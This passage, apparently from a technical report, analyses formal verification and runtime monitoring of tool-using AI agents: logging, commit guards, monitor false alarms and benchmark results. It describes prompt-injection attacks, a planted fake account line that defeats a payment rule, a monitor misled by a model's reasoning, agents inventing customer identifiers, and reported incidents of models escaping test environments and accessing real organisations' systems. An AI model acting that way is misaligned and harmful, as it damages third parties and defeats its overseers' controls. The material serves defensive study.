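To check a recovery procedure, an engineer divides the state in the description into the part that survives a crash and the part that does not. The crash step is then:

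`memory′ = empty ∧ log′ = log ∧ world′ = world`

The crash step has no precondition, so the solver can place a crash between any two other steps, including during recovery. The engineer also splits execution into sending the request, the effect at the service and the arrival of the reply, so that a crash or delay can fall between any of these. A retry step resends any call that has an intent but no outcome. Each concurrent call has its own copy of the variables, and the solver chooses which call moves next. Limiting the number of crashes to two makes the search smaller, but the result covers only runs with at most two crashes.

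Suppose the runtime numbers its calls from 1 and keeps the counter in memory. It saves intent records in the background and executes a call once the log contains a record with that call's number. The solver could return this counterexample:

| Step | Event | Records on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | assign number 1 to "read the invoice" | none |
| 2 | save the record | 1: read the invoice |
| 3 | execute call 1 | 1: read the invoice |
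| 4 | crash, which clears the counter | 1: read the invoice |
| 5 | restart | 1: read the invoice |
| 6 | assign number 1 to "charge the customer" | 1: read the invoice |
| 7 | execute call 1 | 1: read the invoice |

The runtime charges the customer without recording the charge, because the old record has the same number as the new request. A temporal formula that uses the runtime's own numbers accepts this trace too. The description therefore needs a second serial number, unique to each request, that the formula can use but the runtime cannot. The runtime can avoid matching an old record to a new request by keeping its counter on disk or by adding a new run identifier after every restart.

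Pydantic's ledger stores each tool call's latest status under a run identifier and a tool-call identifier, but model providers may reuse tool-call identifiers. If a second run also reused the run identifier, it could overwrite the status of an unfinished call and erase the warning that the call may have run, so Pydantic rejects reused run identifiers.

A description with two copies of the runtime can also reveal errors that occur when a standby takes over from a machine that seems to have failed but is only disconnected. In LogAct, the new copy records its takeover in the log, and every component must ignore later intentions from the old copy. If the takeover is entry 9 and an intention from the old copy is entry 10, no component may execute entry 10. An action that the old executor has already started is harder to stop, so either the services must refuse requests from the old copy or the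 actions must be safe to repeat.

Pi's developers plan a similar search on the real code. Their tests run a set of example sessions, save a copy of the storage after every step, and recover from each copy twice, in case a second crash interrupts recovery. This tests the real code, including the storage code, at every crash point in those sessions, but it doesn't cover other sessions.

### When the runtime cannot write to the log

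If the log is unavailable, a runtime can fail closed (refuse to act) or fail open (act without a record). The owner's rule requires it to fail closed.

Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and encryption keys, works this way. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, once an operator has enabled logging, Vault completes a request only if at least one log destination has saved the record. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* explains that if the disk holding the only log fills up, Vault stops serving requests until someone frees or adds space. An operator can't add a second destination at that point, because Vault would have to log that request too. HashiCorp recommends setting one up in advance. Agents need this precaution at least as much, since an agent that prints huge amounts of output could fill its own log disk.

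Even this rule has a gap. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* notes that Vault keeps serving requests after someone deletes its log file, because the operating system still accepts writes to the open file. Those records may be lost once Vault closes the file.

Failing closed prevents an action when the log write before it fails, but if the outcome record fails, the action may already have happened. When Xu injected errors into evidence writes after execution, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the runtime did not mark them complete without that evidence.

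Durable logging also takes time. On Linux, Xu's simplest runtime completed 319 operations per second. A version with durable authorisation and an ordinary log completed 163, and the full version completed 42. The full version also queries, seals its evidence and does other work, so logging accounts for only part of the difference. The delay probably matters little for most agents, because the language model is much slower. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the model's responses took up most of a 30-second programming task, even when the log was on remote servers.

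### Tampering and false records

A hash is a short value computed from some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)`

Here rᵢ is record i and H is the hash function. If someone edits, removes or reorders records in the middle of the log, the stored hashes no longer match. Xu's runtime detected all 89 changes that could be evaluated, but none of them without the chain and its checks. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean runs.

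Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash. Cutting off the most recent records leaves a shorter but valid chain. Xu's runtime authenticates each link with a secret key, which stops forgery by anyone without the key. Saving the latest hash on a separate machine reveals both kinds of tampering for records up to the last saved hash.

Separate storage can also restrict who may write each kind of record. In LogAct, the executor runs code written by the language model, so it has no permission to add approvals. It can still report false results. If the agent's code has altered the executor, the log may record that a command ran when it did not. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that comparing the log with the environment can in principle detect this. Metere's correspondence check makes such a comparison for some effects.

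Neither a hash chain nor separate storage can correct a record that was false or incomplete from the start. If an agent describes a command as "remove temporary files" but the command deletes the source code, the chain preserves the wrong description. The intent record should therefore contain the exact command and a hash of any script it runs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened from a log that records a database call without its arguments or the data it returned.

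### Approvals and facts that go out of date

An intent record can go out of date before the runtime acts on it. Suppose the runtime logs an approved intent to delete an unused file, the machine is down all weekend, and another program starts using the file on Sunday. On Monday the approval is still in the log, but the file is now in use. The same problem can occur within milliseconds if something changes between a check and the action that depends on it.

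Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied commit guards, checks made at the moment a change takes effect. They used 16 infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database. In one, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before it does, another program either marks the validation as failed, which makes the promotion unsafe, or updates an audit field, which doesn't affect its safety. Either change raises the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18.

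Zheng and colleagues compared three guards:

- The epoch guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
- The version guard blocks it if the snapshot's version number has changed.
- The predicate guard checks the conditions themselves, such as "validation passed", in the same database statement that makes the change.

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers declared in advance. In the 1,600 trials with a harmless change, the epoch guard blocked every action, the version guard blocked 80% and the predicate guard blocked none. So an action can be safe even when its information is out of date, and a guard that checks only for change will block many safe actions. The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes.

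Checking the conditions first and writing in a separate statement allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials when the researchers forced a change between the two, the same rate as with no check. When other programs made changes at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%, because few changes fell within such a short gap. An attacker who can choose the timing would presumably succeed more often.

The predicate guard checks only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that the list didn't cover, and the guard allowed all five. The version guard stopped three because they changed the row it monitored. It missed the other two, including a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, because these were stored in another table. Adding the missing condition to the delete statement wasn't enough when the two operations overlapped, but it worked in all 100 trials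 once both programs had to take the same lock first.

The version number should also come from the runtime's record of what it read. When the guard used the number the language model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some of the models, all of them small, often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the new version.

An agent's next step after a blocked action depends partly on the information the runtime returns. After a harmful change, agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy. The rate was 1.6% when the runtime returned the failed condition and its current value.

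## How blocking actions affects the whole task

A monitor that blocks a forbidden tool call prevents one violation, but the agent still has a task to finish. The agent may find a permitted way to do the work, repeat the forbidden call, try another forbidden route or give up. Task outcomes can therefore differ greatly even when the monitor blocks a high share of violations.

### Three measures on ten runs

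Suppose the coding agent attempts ten tasks under a monitor that misses one route and sometimes blocks harmless calls:

| Runs | What happens | Unsafe calls attempted | Unsafe calls blocked | Task finished correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | the agent works without a block | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | the monitor blocks a harmless call and the agent gives up | 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | the agent writes a faulty fix | 0 | 0 | no |
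| 6 | after one block, the agent finds a permitted way | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | the agent repeats a forbidden call until time runs out | 11 | 11 | no |
| 8 | after five blocks, the agent finds the unguarded route | 6 | 5 | yes |
| 9–10 | after one block each, the agent gives up | 2 | 2 | no |

- **Interception rate:** the monitor blocked 19 of 20 unsafe calls, or 95%.
- **False-alarm rate:** runs 1 to 5 contained no unsafe call, and the monitor stopped one of them, or 20%.
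- **Safe success rate:** the agent finished runs 1, 2, 3 and 6 correctly and without a violation, or 40%. Run 8 doesn't count, because one violation got through.

Run 7 accounts for more than half of the unsafe calls. Without it, the interception rate would be 8 of 9, or 89%. An agent that gets stuck can therefore inflate a monitor's interception rate.

We also need to know what would have happened without the monitor. Suppose the agent would have finished the task in every run except run 5, but broken a rule in runs 6 to 10. Overall success would then have been 90% and safe success 40%. The monitor cut overall success to 50% but left safe success unchanged, because run 6 became a safe success and run 4 stopped being one.

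Zheng and colleagues tested three commit guards. All three prevented every unsafe write under the declared conditions, but two of them also reduced the number of safe completions. The safe completion rate was 54.5% with no guard, 74.4% with the predicate guard, 38.1% with the version guard and 29.0% with the epoch guard.

### The verifier tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success on τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks. It tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 episodes in total. The unguarded agent called tools directly. In the guarded version, Triad-Safety, the same language model acted in turn as planner, actor and verifier. The verifier had the policy rules and could reject a proposed call and give a reason. After three rejections in one turn, the runtime accepted the last proposal anyway.

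The interception rate reached 94.1%, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Safe success stayed below 5% in all four guarded settings:

| Model and tasks | Overall success, unguarded | Overall success, guarded | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
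| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier didn't lower it in any setting. These results are evidence that blocking did little to help the agents work safely, but not that it made them worse. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though some of the extra tokens went to the planner.

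The most common violation was making up an identifier, which happened in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the lookup, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. The verifier's instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for data, including searches for a customer's identity. This probably explains how a verifier with such a high interception rate let through a violation in almost every episode. Sah and colleagues recommend a rule that accepts only identifiers found earlier in the conversation or in a tool's output, which would catch made-up ones.

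The other cause they give is poor recovery. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. Recovery did sometimes work. For example, when the verifier rejected a flight change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity, the agent asked for the details and finished the task. Allowing more retries would probably not help much, because only 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time.

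However, these agents usually failed even without rejections or tool errors, completing 21.3% of such episodes. They completed 18.7% of episodes that had only rejections and 7.7% of those that had both. Harder tasks may lead to more rejections, so blocking may not have caused even the small gap between the first two figures.

### When enforcement raises safe success

Kamath and colleagues used the same 165 tasks and found that having the model replace forbidden calls, as Agent-C does, usually raised safe success, which they call utility. These are the results for ordinary retail tasks:

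| Model | Unguarded | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 7.2% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | not tested | not tested | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% |

Generating an alternative action explains only part of the gain in safe success. AgentSpec, which was configured here only to reject disallowed calls, also raised safe success for every Qwen model on both kinds of task. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, it had a higher rate than Agent-C (38.7% versus 35.8%). On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, Agent-C reached 36.5% when it queried the model again instead of controlling its generation, so controlled generation accounts for less than six of the 31 percentage points that Agent-C added.

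The quality of the check seems to matter more. Agent-C's rule that the customer must own the order would stop an invented "John Doe" from opening someone else's order. DynaGuard, a language-model judge like the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study, lowered safe success on retail tasks for all three Qwen models.

The possible gain from enforcement also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already followed them in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, so enforcement could turn at most 7% of tasks from violations into safe successes. That limit was 62% for Qwen3-32B, which followed the rules in 38% of tasks.

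Overall success can rise too if the benchmark counts violations as failures. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, reports this for airline tasks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong final state, which fails the task, so blocking the call gives the agent a chance to recover. Success did not fall on tasks where the check never fired. Overall success fell slightly on retail tasks, which *NOMOS* attributes to the order in which agents made changes rather than to the check.

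The message an agent receives after a block also matters. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench. Overall success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run, and 70.9% when it was also given the broken rule and a hint. The fuller message raised the number of recoveries after a block from 34 to 48. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that agents made fewer unsafe retries when notices were more informative.

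When a call is denied, the runtime can also look for a permitted alternative. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks to spend 70 more, Sankar and colleagues' repair tool can propose spending 40 instead and prove that the policy allows it. In a test on recorded denials, the tool found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 calls denied because of an argument's value. The researchers have not yet connected it to a live agent, and a smaller payment helps only if the task can be done with one.

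### Would stronger models change the result?

Sah and colleagues didn't test larger models, which they say may give different results. Larger models would almost certainly not have the same near-zero rate of safe success, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more than 70% of the same retail tasks safely without a guard.

The two studies differ in more than model strength, though. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, yet it reached 11.3% unguarded. Sah and colleagues' audit counted any identifier without a source as a violation, while Kamath and colleagues checked the rules they had encoded. One study simulated customers with a 7-billion-parameter model and the other with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

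Even stronger models solve fewer tasks under a strict policy. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports results on 82 coding tasks under three security policies, one of them derived from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Claude Opus 5 solved 76.8% of the tasks under the first policy and 70.7% under the NIST-derived one. Claude Fable 5 fell from 77.6% to 73.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.4% to 58.9%. All 82 tasks were known to be solvable under the NIST-derived policy, so the drops presumably come from agents failing to find a permitted solution. Agents rarely ran into the policy on most tasks, and a small number of tasks accounted for most of the blocked actions.

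### False alarms on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured false alarms by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic, which can express rules about particular objects and times. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
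- turning off a protection
- paying money
- sending data out
- changing a device or setting

A script assigned tools to these classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

In GPT-4o runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, whose attacks chain together tool calls that look harmless individually, the rules caught the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%), but STAC has no harmless runs for comparison.

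The false alarms come largely from missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes a single message at the start, so nobody can approve an action that the agent proposes later. A rule that allows payments only after approval therefore blocks every payment. On the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In τ-bench, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of recorded runs, so the same rules could separate approved actions from unapproved ones.

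The payment rule alone had a false-alarm rate of 44% on banking tasks. Restricting it to payments to accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier account data lowered that rate to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat this narrower rule by planting one line that looked like account data, which made the rule accept 94% of the payments it had flagged. This attack stopped working when the rule counted only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, and the false-alarm and detection rates stayed the same.

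False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack. At the general rules' detection and false-alarm rates, 100,000 runs would produce about 70 real alarms and 29,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these rules are suitable for sorting runs for human review but not for blocking.

A monitor can also stop useful work by correctly enforcing a policy that is too strict for the job. On DTap, another attack benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read but not to write. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 53.1% to 12.5% for harmless tasks. It did not change for the harmless telecom tasks, which needed no writes.

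### What a recording cannot show

A recording contains only what the agent did when nothing blocked it. After the first call that the monitor would have refused, the recording no longer shows what the agent would do with the monitor running.

The 29.3% is therefore the share of harmless runs in which at least one action would have been blocked, not the share of tasks that would have failed. After a block, an agent might ask the user for approval and continue, or it might abandon the task. It might also respond to a false alarm by trying a forbidden action that it would not otherwise have tried.

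The detection rate has the same problem. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. Blocking that earlier call might have ended the attack, or the agent might have reached the same goal with another tool. Replay can't measure the safe success rate, because the guarded task never runs. Tether's low false-positive rates also come from recorded runs, so they don't show how many tasks a guarded agent would finish.

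### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Each claim started at High and lost one level for each of four possible problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, narrow or artificial test settings, and imprecision, for example when only one study supports the claim. Seven fell to Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two were Moderate. Starting at High was fairly lenient, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low.

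The verifier tax, one of the seven, rests on a single study of one benchmark, and nobody has replicated the figures. The review also overstates the results. It says that enforcement reduces safe success, but this did not happen in any of Sah and colleagues' settings. It attributes agents' invented identifiers to the monitor blocking the legitimate path, but unguarded agents often invented them too.

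The claim that runtime enforcement can reach 100% conformance also received a grade of Very Low. This grade is less informative because Agent-C's conformance is based on a proof, so replication would be more useful for testing whether tasks still succeed than for checking conformance.

There is also little evidence on delay. Of the six enforcement systems the review compares, only AgentSpec has its overhead quantified in milliseconds. The review lists Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified", but Kamath and colleagues report times for whole tasks. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds unguarded, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. AgentSpec's checks take only milliseconds, so most of its extra 76 seconds probably came from the model generating new calls after a rejection and from steps the policy requires, such as identifying the customer.

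## What the two kinds of check guarantee together

A check before use and a monitor during the run can together support the conclusion that every run of the system obeys a rule. The conclusion follows if six conditions hold:

- Specification: the formal rule matches what the owner meant.
- Mediation: every relevant action reaches the monitor.
- Mapping: the events that reach the monitor describe those actions correctly.
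- Code: the monitor gives the right verdict on every input it can meet.
- Trusted components: the kernel, the proxy, the disk and the rest of the trusted computing base work.
- Environment: the surroundings match the engineer's description of them.

Suppose the agent tries to write to `/etc/hosts`. Mediation means the attempt reaches the monitor, and correct mapping means the monitor receives it as a write to that file. Correct code then refuses it, and a working kernel carries out the refusal. The specification condition ensures that the owner wanted this write refused. The environment condition covers facts the other steps depend on, such as that no second computer can write to the same disk.

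The argument does not depend on the language model, so it holds for any model and any injected text. If any condition is false, the argument no longer rules out a violation, though one may never happen. An engineer who is 95% sure of each of the six conditions can be only about 74% sure that all of them hold if the possible errors are independent, and perhaps as little as 70% sure if they are not.

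### What supports each condition

| Condition | Check before use | Check during the run | What people still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | containment queries, sample traces | a person reviews blocked calls | the examples cover the cases that matter |
| Mediation | search for routes around the monitor, attempts to bypass it | a second barrier, comparison of the log with actual effects | no route escaped both the search and the tests |
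| Mapping | fuzzing, proofs about small parsers | comparison of reported and observed effects | untested mechanisms behave like tested ones |
| Code | bounded search or inductive proof | refusal of inputs larger than the proof covers | the proof tool and compiler are correct |
| Trusted components | proofs for a few small systems | a second, independent barrier | the remaining software and hardware work |
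| Environment | tests of the actual installation | assertions about networks, clocks and disks | nobody overlooked a relevant fact |

The code condition is the easiest to prove because it concerns one small program. The mapping is harder to prove, and Sistla and colleagues tested theirs instead of proving it correct.

Engineers sometimes assume mediation without establishing it. A runtime can read skill files in the SKILL.md format and still have a tool that skips the check, as SaltBench's file-reading tool skipped its sandbox. Metere nevertheless writes that every runtime that adopts the format can intercept every tool call, which is the only fact Metere needs about the language model's side of the system.

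### A policy verified before use and applied to each action

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, combine the two kinds of check as follows:

1. A language model turns the owner's English request and a description of the agent into a Python policy function and a list of constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. A validation step looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
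3. The system generates unit tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model.
5. During the run, the function judges each action before the agent executes it.

The constraints form a contract like those in Kani, which logicians write as `{precondition} policy {postcondition}`. The contract also requires the function to finish. For the write rule, the precondition could be that the path is absolute and contains no links or `..`, and the postcondition could be that the function returns "allow" only for paths inside `/work`. Nagini's proof covers every input that meets the precondition, so it has no bound *k*.

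This proof supports the code condition but not the mapping, because at run time a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. If the agent runs a script that writes to `/etc/hosts`, and the language model fills in `/work/out.txt`, the function works as verified but checks the wrong path and allows the write. The specification also depends on people, because a language model writes both the function and the constraints. Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check the constraints by hand.

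VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate to 0% for all four models tested on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through prompt injections, poisoned memory and hidden triggers. Without a defence, the rate was between 49.9% and 63.7%. However, a language-model judge with the same information also reached 0%, so this result doesn't show any benefit from the proof. Agents did complete more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge. The completion rate was 67.3% compared with 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 85.1% compared with 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

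The response to a violation made a large difference. These are averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| end the task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| block the whole action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| block only the offending tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| explain the violation and block the tool call | 0.0% | 63.3% |

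Explaining the violation accounts for most of the gain in completed tasks. But some attacks succeeded when the runtime only explained violations without blocking them, so a verified verdict gives no guarantee if the agent can ignore it.

Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The policy function alone cut average attack success from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached 0% before they added formal verification. No successful attacks remained, so the benchmark could not measure what verification contributes. Verification would help with inputs that the tests missed, and measuring that would require a set of policies with rare faults.

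The proof did not prevent every access-control error. VeriGuard made no mistakes on EICU-AC, which restricts hospital staff to certain databases. On Mind2Web-SC, which bars some users from certain web tasks, it was right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases. With GPT-4o it caught 99% of the forbidden actions, and 91.3% of its refusals were correct. If Nagini accepted these policies, the mistakes must have come from the constraints or from the arguments the language model supplied.

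### Turning the bound of a proof into a runtime limit

Checking a monitor with Kani or CBMC usually gives a bounded result, which may not fully establish the code condition. Suppose the monitor for the logging rule stores call identifiers in a table with 1,024 entries and mistakenly treats a full table as containing every identifier. A proof harness that adds at most eight entries never fills the table, so the solver finds no violation. In use, the monitor approves unlogged calls once the table is full.

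A runtime assertion can close this gap by enforcing the harness's assumption that the table is small. If the monitor refuses new calls whenever the table holds more than eight entries, its decision code runs only on tables that the solver covered. Eight entries may be enough, because the monitor can delete an entry when the call starts. The same method works for path lengths, although a limit of a few dozen characters would block access to some ordinary files.

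Limiting the length of a session is harder, because each new session must also start from a state that the search covered. A fresh prompt doesn't ensure this if the agent has left a copy of a secret in `/work`. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar limit for AI systems in general. The operator approves a system for a fixed period, after which the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

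If the description of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps gives the real system a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of obeying the rule. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. The formula suits occasional failures, such as disk errors, but is much less useful for a firewall misconfigured before the run, because that error affects every step.

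Runtime checks can detect some of these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the description is wrong and having a trustworthy backup ready, because switching off a system such as a moving car can be dangerous. A coding agent can usually just stop, but if it is halfway through changing a database, the runtime may need a way to restore the old version.

### A test network with an open connection

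Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which the environment condition failed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, which occurred in tests that an outside partner had built. Claude models received prompts stating that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, from January, in September.

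A model checker would not have found this fault if the engineer had described the test network as having no internet connection. The sentence in the prompt did not enforce anything.

The testers could have detected the connection before use with two checks. They could have run a containment query on the real firewall and routing settings to check whether any permitted connection leaves the test network. They could also have tried to contact their own outside server from inside the network. This attempt should fail if the network is isolated. Repeating it from a machine known to have outside access would show that the test can detect a connection. They would have needed to run this test from every machine in the exercise, because the open access was on machines that the models reached during the tests.

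A check at the start can miss a later change to the settings, and these runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A gateway outside the test machines could enforce a rule throughout:

`G (connect(a) → a ∈ R)`

Here `R` contains the addresses of the test network and the service that runs the model. The gateway would refuse the first connection to any other address and could end the run. This barrier also depends on mediation, because the gateway has to sit on every route out of the network.

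Anthropic reached similar conclusions. In July it said that checking all internet access paths and monitoring logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor network activity during it. Prompts should also give instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than make claims about the environment that may be false.

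A monitor that judges a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review the model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. The gateway's address check doesn't have this weakness because its rule depends only on the destination.

After the isolation failed, the outcome depended on how the models behaved. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript, it usually continued.

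Other incidents that summer happened under different conditions. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw in a trusted component. A connection test before the run might well have passed. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude had internet access by design and used it to take unauthorised actions. An isolation check would not have helped there, so the testers would have needed a rule about which outside systems the model could contact.

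### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues add that testing cannot replace such guarantees, since an adversary may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. Their design has a safety specification, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier that checks those predictions against the specification.

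Andrew Dickson thinks the specification and the world model are the weak points of Guaranteed Safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes his example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its software, but the proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. The essay replies that a description can be sound without being exact. A proof may need to assume only that a temperature stays below some limit, and runtime monitors can watch for readings that contradict this. Engineers make a similar approximation when they assume that a language model may request any tool call.

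A conditional guarantee still needs runtime monitoring because its proof cannot establish that its assumptions are true. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee.

For the file rule, the supporters have the better case. Paths and permissions are digital objects with exact definitions, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A more capable model cannot make a correct path check accept `/etc/hosts`, but it may be better at finding a flaw in the kernel. The trusted-components condition therefore becomes less likely to hold as models improve, although the proof is unaffected. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to operating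 systems and hardware. That would remove many flaws, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

The logging rule depends more on the physical world, because a "durable" record must survive a power cut. A proof can show that the runtime waits for the disk's confirmation, but a faulty disk may confirm a record that it later loses. The engineer can make the more cautious assumption that either of two disks may lose its data at any time, and require confirmation from both. The rule then holds as long as at least one disk keeps each record. Andrew Dickson's objection still applies, since a fire could destroy both disks, but the remaining assumption is narrow enough to test, and a third disk elsewhere would make it more likely to hold.

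A rule against causing harm fails on both points he raises. There is no agreed definition of harm, and predicting it may require a model of how people will use the agent's work. Supporters largely accept this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues write that harm is vague and that measurable substitutes can fail once a capable system optimises for them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier problems, such as computer security. The essay in reply to the critics describes the approach as unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

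The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI will help write the specifications and world models in time. Andrew Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with specifications and models, and the evidence on agents so far fits that view. Language models already write proofs for Tether, but they often mistranslate English access rules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but says it is no substitute for other work on AI safety.

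An owner can replace "do no harm" with a stricter rule that a program can check, such as a ban on all network traffic, which also blocks some harmless activity. But a coding agent could obey that ban and still write a billing program that charges customers twice.
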